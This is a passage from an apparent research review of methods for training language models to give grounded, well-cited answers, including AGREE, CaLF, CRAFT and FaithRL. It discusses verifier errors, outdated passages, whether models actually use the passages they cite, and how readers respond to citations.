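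One way to slow this down is to mix reference samples into every round, which keeps the model within a bounded distance of where it began. In the analysis by Ferbach and colleagues, these samples can come from the original model, so a developer who has only queries could keep some of the first model's answers in each training set. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) instead proposes alternating between conflicting rewards. START does something loosely similar when it trains against thin answers and poorly supported ones together.

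### Where an imperfect checker leads

A checker brings in information from outside the loop, which is why selection can improve a model where plain repetition can't. But it brings in its errors too. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, studied this with linear regression, where the model is a set of numbers θ that predicts one quantity from others. The verifier has its own slightly wrong idea of the right values, θ_c, and accepts only data points close to what θ_c predicts. Apart from sampling noise, the squared distance between the model and θ_c shrinks by a constant factor in each round:

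average of ‖θₖ − θ_c‖² ≤ ρ²ᵏ × average of ‖θ₀ − θ_c‖² + noise, with ρ < 1

So the model converges to the verifier's judgments, and reaches the truth only if they are right. If they are wrong, the model can still improve at first. Suppose the true value is 10, the verifier's value is 11, the model starts at 6, and each round halves its distance to the verifier's value. The model moves to 8.5, then 9.75, then 10.4 and 10.7. Its error falls from 4 to 0.25 in two rounds, then grows towards 1. But someone who measured progress with the verifier would see improvement in every round.

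A stricter verifier brings the model to the same endpoint faster. If this finding carries over to language models, raising AGREE's citation threshold wouldn't correct a checker's tendency to overrate shared words.

The experiments by Yi and colleagues are limited but agree with the theory. A small image generator initially trained on only 500 handwritten digits improved greatly over 40 rounds with a good verifier, then levelled off. With weak verifiers it stopped improving early or got worse, and without one it deteriorated badly. In a test on news summaries, a language model with 135 million parameters improved over several rounds and then stabilised, while training on unfiltered summaries brought no gain. The verifier in that test compared each summary with a human one, so it used information that isn't available when training on queries alone. Theorists are still working out how far verification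 can replace fresh data, and *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) studies this question, also for linear regression.

In most results with larger language models, the gains come early and come from using existing abilities more reliably. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* trained Gemma 3 4B for three rounds on its own solutions. The share of logic puzzles it solved in one attempt rose from 31.0% to 44.1%, but the share it solved at least once in 32 attempts stayed at about 78%. *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (2025) reports a slight decline in the share solved with many attempts. It also reports that as Llama-3.2-3B trained, its accuracy at judging its own answers fell below its accuracy at solving the problems. An outside checker avoids this because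 its weights don't change.

Easy queries can also crowd out hard ones in the training data. In vision-language models, *Counteracting Matthew Effect in Self-Improvement of LVLMs through Head-Tail Re-balancing* (2025) found that hard queries made up a shrinking share of the self-generated data over successive rounds, and that the model's own responses were much shorter than the original ones. AGREE keeps exactly one answer per query, so hard queries keep their share of the data, but the model trains on some bad answers. A filter like START's removes bad answers but can let the share of hard queries shrink.

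How long a loop can run depends on what enters it from outside. In *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025), a single small model retrained on its own text did best at first, but its predictions of text worsened quickly over ten rounds. Dividing the data among four models gave the best average. Grounded training has an advantage because retrieved passages are mostly human writing and a developer can supply new ones each round. START loses this advantage because it trains on documents that the model invented.

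### Training with more than queries

Four newer methods use stronger signals than a checker's ranking. All of them need something that unlabelled queries don't provide.

*A3* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a stronger model, GPT-4, to write questions and cited answers from related Wikipedia passages. The researchers kept the 13,225 of 31,823 examples whose citation F1 was at least 0.9 according to the TRUE checker, and added irrelevant passages to imitate poor retrieval. For preference optimisation, a program made most of the worse answers by adding, removing or swapping citations, and a language model wrote the rest from irrelevant passages alone. Most pairs differ only in their citations, so they give DPO-style training little signal for changing the content.

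The preference stage improved citation recall without much loss of correctness. On ASQA, Llama-3.1-8B's recall rose from 80.0 to 82.7 and its correctness from 31.3 to 32.5. On ELI5, recall rose from 40.4 to 48.8, while correctness fell slightly, from 7.6 to 7.4. Wang and colleagues found that filtering helped only with a high threshold. Even then, human raters judged just 78 of 100 examples sampled from the filtered training data to be well supported.

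The other three methods use reinforcement learning with reference answers. In *Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards*, Sim, Pala and colleagues (2025) trained models with GRPO in two stages. In the first stage, a statement earns 0.5 if it contains a reference answer and another 0.5 if its citation is correct, but loses 0.5 if the citation is wrong. The second stage adds questions that the passages can't answer and a reward for declining to answer them.

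Rewarding correct answers didn't always increase correctness. For Qwen3-8B, already fine-tuned on answers from GPT-4, GRPO raised the citation score on ASQA from 80.7 to 89.3 but lowered correctness from 63.9 to 52.4. On QAMPARI, where questions have long lists of answers, correctness fell from 56.6 to 44.0 and the citation score also fell. Sim and colleagues suspect that the strict reward makes a model give only its one or two highest-confidence answers. Exact matching may also have scored some correct answers too low because they were worded differently. On ELI5, the same training raised the citation score from 38.7 to 53.4 with almost no change in correctness.

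Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?*, reached a happier result with CRAFT, which also uses GRPO. The model writes a plan, names the documents it will use, reasons from them and gives a short answer. Rewards cover the format, the match with documents that people marked as relevant, the match with the reference answer, and a larger model's verdict on whether the reasoning is consistent and supported. After training on 20,000 questions, Qwen2.5-7B improved on both counts:

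| Test set | Correct answers, before | Correct answers, after | Faithful reasoning, before | Faithful reasoning, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 35.8% | 53.1% | 58.5% | 83.9% |
| HotpotQA | 56.5% | 64.1% | 83.3% | 96.3% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 57.9% | 78.2% | 76.9% | 96.8% |

Most of this came from the labels. Without the larger model's verdicts in the reward, faithfulness on MuSiQue still reached 82.0% and correctness 51.5%. The same larger model judged the final results, but it agreed with human annotators on 93% of individual verdicts in a check of 500 answers.

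*FaithRL* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2026) assigns credit to individual reasoning steps, using a verifier that compares each step with evidence annotators marked in advance. When an answer does better than its group, its unsupported steps aren't rewarded, and when it does worse, its supported steps aren't penalized. The reward for the final answer depends on the model's correctness rate x₀ and error rate y₀ before training. The reward is y₀ for a right answer, −x₀ for a wrong one, and zero for declining a question that has an answer. Guessing therefore has a positive expected reward only if the chance of being right exceeds x₀/(x₀ + y₀). Qwen2.5-7B started at 59% correct and 16% wrong on MuSiQue, which would put this threshold at about 78%.

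Averaged over three test sets, ordinary GRPO raised this model's share of correct answers from 67.8% to 82.8%, with 14.4% wrong. FaithRL gave 82.4% correct and only 7.3% wrong. Each of its two parts gave fewer correct answers alone, 79.8% with the special reward and 77.8% with the step-level credit.

CRAFT and FaithRL both reward right answers directly, on questions with one short answer that a program can check. They were also tested on such questions, where a model can't lose points by leaving items off a list. Their results therefore don't show that support and correctness always rise together.

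### When simple selection is still the better choice

The case for AGREE's simpler procedure is strongest when a developer has only queries. A company with many customer questions usually lacks reference answers and marked evidence, and it may not have permission to train on a stronger model's output. START also works under these conditions, and its citation scores suggest that rejected answers are worth using. The sampled answers have already been scored, so adding one preference stage takes little extra work. The risk is a loss of correctness, as seen on ELI5, which a developer can't detect without at least a small test set with reference answers.

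The methods differ more in how much computing they need. AGREE samples 18,000 answers once, before training, and its Llama model was trained on two graphics processors. Sim and colleagues use two GRPO stages, with eight answers per question and four passes, which produce about 106,000 answers that the program must score during training. START used eight processors, and Huang and colleagues list the time its rounds take as a limitation. FaithRL needed 13.7% more processor time than GRPO.

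Fine-tuning on a fixed set of chosen answers is also less likely to go wrong. With GRPO, the instruction-following version of Llama-3.1-8B went from answering almost no questions to answering every one, including those it should have declined. Qwen3-4B's correctness on ASQA fell 11 points, and its overall score ended lower than before training. CRAFT's smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, learned the required format but almost never answered correctly. With AGREE, by contrast, a developer can read a sample of the 4,500 chosen answers before training and discard the set if too many are copied or empty.

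Simple selection is a poor choice when the model almost never produces a good answer. In that case, a warm-up or a stronger teacher will help more than extra samples. Ignoring existing reference answers also makes little sense. If the first round goes well, a second may be worth running on new queries and passages, but START's third round added only 1.5 points of citation F1 on ASQA and 0.3 on ELI5.

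## Supported, true and actually used: what the training signal leaves out

The grounding score depends only on the sentences of an answer and the passages they cite. Two answers with the same words and citations get the same score, even if one was based on the passages and the other on the model's memory. The score also doesn't measure whether the passages are correct. These limits cause problems when a passage is out of date, when a true statement appears in none of the passages, and when the model answers from memory and adds a citation that happens to agree.

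### When the passage is wrong

AGREE's passages came from a 20 December 2018 snapshot of Wikipedia, when Theresa May was British prime minister. Suppose a developer had used them in 2020, after Boris Johnson had replaced her, and each of the model's samples was equally likely to name May or Johnson. The checker would accept May and reject Johnson. The best-supported of four samples would name May unless all four named Johnson, so the outdated answer would enter the training data about 94% of the time.

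One such example does little harm, because few other queries depend on who was prime minister. But the model also learns to prefer the passage to its memory, and this carries over to other queries. That helps if the passages are newer than the model's training data and hurts if they are older.

Models already follow passages closely without this training. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, asked six models questions from ASQA after replacing a value in the passages, usually a date, with a false one. Among the answers they could classify, between 84% and 99% repeated the false value, depending on the model. They usually shifted dates by 18 to 40 years, which is a larger error than most outdated facts would contain. When they shifted dates by only two to five years, the two models they tested this way followed the passage even more often, in 95% and 92% of cases.

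The largest Qwen2.5 model tested, with 14 billion parameters, answered more usefully in about a quarter of cases, reporting the passage's date, giving the true one and warning that the source seemed wrong. Most readers would want this warning, but it would lower a grounding score, since no passage supports it or the true date. An answer that repeats the false date without comment would score higher, so best-of-n selection would probably train the model to omit such warnings.

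*Learning to generate answers with citations via factual consistency models* directly measures the gap between support and truth. MistralOrca, trained with CaLF, wrote short biographies from Wikipedia passages. FactScore then split each biography into small claims and calculated its factual precision, the share of those claims that were true.

| Training | Citation recall | Factual precision | Factual precision when the model may decline |
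|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on a few examples | 69.3 | 78.7 | 86.1 |
| CaLF | 92.7 | 83.4 | 88.9 |

CaLF's citation recall was 23 points higher than ordinary fine-tuning's, but its factual precision was less than 5 points higher. Errors by the checker probably explain little of the difference, because human raters gave CaLF's citations an F1 of 97.3 on a sample of 30 biographies. The researchers suspect the retriever, which may return a passage about someone else, perhaps a person with a similar name. The model can then cite that passage accurately and still write a false biography.

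To test this, they made the model decline whenever no passage title matched the person's name. Factual precision rose to 88.9 for CaLF and 86.1 for ordinary fine-tuning. This rule improved precision by more than CaLF's training did, but FactScore counts only the biographies that the model writes, so declining makes a high score easier to reach. Passages still helped overall, since ChatGPT without retrieval scored 71.8.

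A model's answers can also be more accurate without being better supported. In the contract experiments, one model gave much more accurate verdicts than the other but quoted evidence only about as well.

### True statements that no passage contains

CaLF's evaluation includes a stricter correctness score, which counts an expected fact only if the retrieved passages support it. Subtracting this score from ordinary correctness gives the share of expected facts that a model states without support from the passages. For the three models in the main experiments, this share averaged 8.1% on ASQA with prompting and 7.3% after CaLF. On ELI5 it fell from 7.7% to 5.6%, so the models stated over a quarter fewer correct facts from memory.

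The loss was larger where the passages were worse. For ELI5, the program searched a huge, noisy collection of web pages with BM25, a fast keyword-matching method. Human ratings gave CaLF's citations there an F1 of 82.7, compared with 68.7 for ordinary fine-tuning, but its informativeness was low (3.3 out of 5). The researchers attribute the low informativeness to poor search results.

Unlike CaLF, AGREE doesn't select for expected facts, so it might discard more true statements, but it teaches the model to mark the unsupported statements that remain.

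### Flagging, omitting and declining

When the passages lack a fact, a model can state it and flag it as unsupported, leave it out, or decline to answer. Suppose an answer has three supported sentences that each score 0.9, and including the missing fact would take a fourth.

| Response | What the reader gets | Grounding score |
|---|---|---|
| Flag the fact | Three supported sentences and the fact, with a warning | 2.7 / 4 = 0.675 |
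| Omit the fact | Three supported sentences | 2.7 / 3 = 0.90 |
| Decline to answer | A refusal | Anywhere from 0 to 1, depending on whether the checker accepts the refusal as supported |

AGREE's training format teaches the model to flag unsupported sentences, as Ye and colleagues intended, but the selection rule penalizes responses that contain them. After a single round of selection, the training data still include many flagged sentences, since often none of the four samples is fully supported. If a developer repeated the procedure, such sentences would probably become rarer. Leaving flagged sentences out of the average would remove the penalty, but a model could then fill its answers with flagged guesses without lowering its score.

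The score most reliably rewards leaving claims out. This works well for asides, such as the remark about legal prose in the grammar answer, but badly for facts the answer depends on. An answer about Robert Wadlow scores better without his height, but the reader can no longer see what the verdict is based on.

*Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) combines flagging with omission. The researchers had models reason about a question before answering, then split each reasoning step into claims and checked the claims against search results. They labelled a step "reliable" if enough of its claims were supported and "unreliable" otherwise. GPT-5 then rewrote the answer so that it relied only on the reliable steps. From the labelled reasoning and rewritten answers, the models learned to flag doubtful material while reasoning and to omit it or tone it down in the answer. In a sample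 of 1,000 answers, the rewriting raised the average factuality score from 67.8% to 79.8%.

The trained models were compared with versions that had learned to decline when they were likely to be wrong. The figures are averages over five tests of long answers.

| Model | Untrained | Trained to decline | Trained to omit unreliable content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 37.9 | 63.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 30.2 | 69.1 |
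| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 44.2 | 73.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 24.2 | 71.8 |

The comparison penalizes declining more than it appears to, because the score combines the share of claims that are supported with the number of supported claims. A refusal therefore always gets zero, even when declining is the right decision. The result still shows that declining a whole question is wasteful when the model knows part of the answer. These tests also relied mainly on the model's memory rather than on supplied passages, and the training used GPT-5 and a search engine, so it needed more than queries and a checker.

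The effect of selection on refusals is hard to predict. In the experiments on copying, rewarding support more than doubled refusals under one method and almost eliminated them under another. Khan and Bhuyan found that refusal rates differed widely even among models whose training had no reward for declining. They gave Qwen2.5-7B and three search agents trained from it the same passages and told them to reply "I don't know" if the passages lacked the answer. On Natural Questions, the original model declined 30% of the time and the agents between 26% and 42%. Across all four datasets, the rates ranged from 15% to 52%. Khan and Bhuyan suspect that some agents declined because they would normally have searched again, which the test didn't allow.

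The reinforcement learning methods that reward justified refusals require either the right answers or labels showing which questions the passages can answer. CaLF's title rule needs neither, but it only suits questions about a named subject. With AGREE, a developer could use the scores already calculated to find queries where all four samples score poorly, and replace the selected answer in the training data with a short refusal. Some of those refusals would be mistakes, because a model can write four bad answers even from good passages.

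### Whether the model used the passage

Because AGREE's checker adds the citations after the model has answered, a citation in the training data means that the passage supports the sentence, not that the model used the passage to write it. Wallat and colleagues call citations added this way unfaithful by design, because they don't reflect how the model produced the answer. That is a little harsh on AGREE, since the model had read all five passages and many of the citations must point to the passage it used. But the training treats these citations the same as those where the passage supports the sentence only by coincidence. The finished model writes its citations as it answers, which Wallat and colleagues consider more likely, but not guaranteed, to make them faithful.

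A single answer can't show whether the model used the passages it was given. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) points out that a model can write identical text from a document or from memory, and looks for the difference in the model's internal activity. Other researchers change the passages and compare the answers.

Wallat and colleagues took a few words from an answer by Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to cite sources. They added the words to a different passage and asked the question again. If the citation moved to that passage, they concluded that the model was matching words instead of citing what it had used. Among answers that repeated the original statement, the citation moved 12% of the time when the passage was random, 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else.

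Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test with Qwen2.5-7B. In one case the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article on Ledger. After they added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon. This happened for 9% to 15% of claims on the three question sets based on Wikipedia, and for 3% on one based on web pages. The three search agents, trained by reinforcement learning to give correct answers, did no better than the original model. The experiment was large enough to detect an improvement of about 7 points.

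They also showed that this kind of test needs a control. When they added the words to a passage that the model had already cited for another sentence, and counted any citation of that passage, the rate was 79% to 90%. Without the added words it was 100%, so the high rate was not evidence that the words had caused the citations. Their main results don't have this problem, but a model that cites the cartoon passage once it contains the words may simply be obeying the instruction to answer from the passages. The test is therefore good evidence that citations follow wording, but weaker evidence about where answers come from.

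The false dates in the experiment by Abbas and colleagues test this more directly. Every passage gives a changed date, so a model that answers with the original date must have remembered it. The smallest Qwen2.5 model did this in 1.2% of cases, the largest in 13.3% and Llama-3.1-8B in 15.7%. The figure for the largest Qwen model would be 20% without the answers that gave both dates and objected to the source. The four models with at least 3 billion parameters attached a citation to 89% to 100% of these remembered answers, about as often as to answers taken from the passages.

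Abbas and colleagues then tested whether a support checker could tell the two kinds of answer apart, and it did no better than chance. They argue that this is unavoidable, because a model that answers from memory cites a passage that agrees with its answer. That argument holds for ordinary passages, but no passage in this experiment contained the remembered date, so a good checker should have detected the mismatch. The failure looks more like the checkers' familiar tendency to miss a single wrong detail.

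The best signal tested compares the probability the model assigns to the date with and without the passages. Given one answer from memory and one from the passages, it ranked them correctly about 79% of the time. Scores based on removing passages or keeping only some of them, as in SelfCite, managed 59% to 67%. Even the best signal was too weak to use, because at most 45% of the answers it flagged as coming from memory actually did. It mostly detects whether the model can give the date without the passages, and a model that can do so may still take the date from the passage. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model could give the original date without any passages in 220 cases, but it followed the altered passages in 191 of them.

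Removing evidence shows how much models depend on passages overall. In *CUE-R*, Jain and Vedam (2026) took questions from HotpotQA and either removed one passage, usually one the model reported using, or replaced it with an unhelpful passage.

| Model | All passages | One removed | One replaced | One duplicated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 8B, 200 questions | 58.5% correct | 28.5% | 27.0% | 58.5% |
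| GPT-5.2, 100 questions | 69.0% correct | 48.0% | 49.0% | 67.0% |

Both models clearly used the passages, since removing just one lowered their scores by 20 to 30 points. But GPT-5.2 still answered nearly half the questions correctly without the passage, either from memory or from the other passages. Removing one passage at a time can also miss a model's reliance on them. In 51 cases where the retriever had found at least two supporting passages, Jain and Vedam removed two of them, first separately and then together. In about 14% of these cases, removing either one alone did no harm, but removing both did.

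Whether a model uses the passage it cites or answers from memory matters when the documents change. Suppose a company shortens its refund period from 30 days to 14. A model that reads the policy will give the new figure, while one that remembers the old policy may keep saying 30 days and cite the new document. Testing on the old policy would not have distinguished the two models, because both could have answered 30 days and cited a passage that gave the reader evidence for it.

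Training could reward a model for using its passages as well as for giving answers they support. Khan and Bhuyan suggest adding their test to reinforcement learning, with a penalty whenever a citation follows the planted words. Training could also change a date in the passages and reward answers that change with it, which would not require reference answers. But this would make a model more likely to follow its passages, including outdated ones. A model that gives the correct date despite a wrong passage fails the test of use.

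### What citations do for readers

Readers can in principle catch some of the errors that training leaves by following the citations. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, tested how people respond to citations. Their 303 participants each asked ten questions of their own, received short answers from GPT-4, and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Some participants saw no citations, others one and others five. The citations came from a Google search for pages that matched the finished answer, so they too were added after the fact. For some participants, the researchers replaced these citations with random links from other people's questions.

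People trusted answers with citations more, and one citation raised trust as much as five. They trusted answers with random citations less than answers with valid ones, so they didn't ignore the citations entirely. But they checked citations in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them (about 10%), and checking meant only moving the mouse over a citation to see the web address. When people checked a random citation, their average trust was 7.55, about the same as for answers without citations (7.73). Trust was also generally lower when people checked, though this may be because sceptical people check more.

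Other studies have similar findings. *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), a randomised experiment with a representative US sample, found that links and citations raised trust even when they were wrong or invented. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026), which includes a user study of several chatbots, reports that people hovered over or clicked references less than 25% of the time on every platform. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Users were still highly satisfied with the answers.

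Citations still make errors easier to find for people who check them, and there is good evidence for this. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that clickable sources made people rely more on correct answers and less on incorrect ones. The sources helped people tell the two apart, which is more useful than a general rise in trust. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) summarizes work by Kim and colleagues, possibly the same experiments, in which people who verified the sources judged better when to rely on an answer, but still sometimes relied on wrong ones. These findings are compatible with the results of Ding and colleagues, who measured trust but did not record whether the answers were right.

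Readers can catch a false claim by checking its citation if the citation doesn't support it, but training for support can make such errors a smaller share of the total. In CaLF's biographies, about 7% of sentences lacked a supporting citation and about 17% of claims were false. Comparing sentences with claims is rough, but it suggests that more than half of the false claims had a citation that supported them. With ordinary fine-tuning, about 31% of sentences lacked support and 21% of claims were false, so checking citations could have exposed many more of the errors.

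A reader who opens the cited passage may still notice problems that the checker can miss, such as that the passage describes a different person with the same name or is several years old. Developers can make these problems easier to spot by showing the source's title and date next to each citation.
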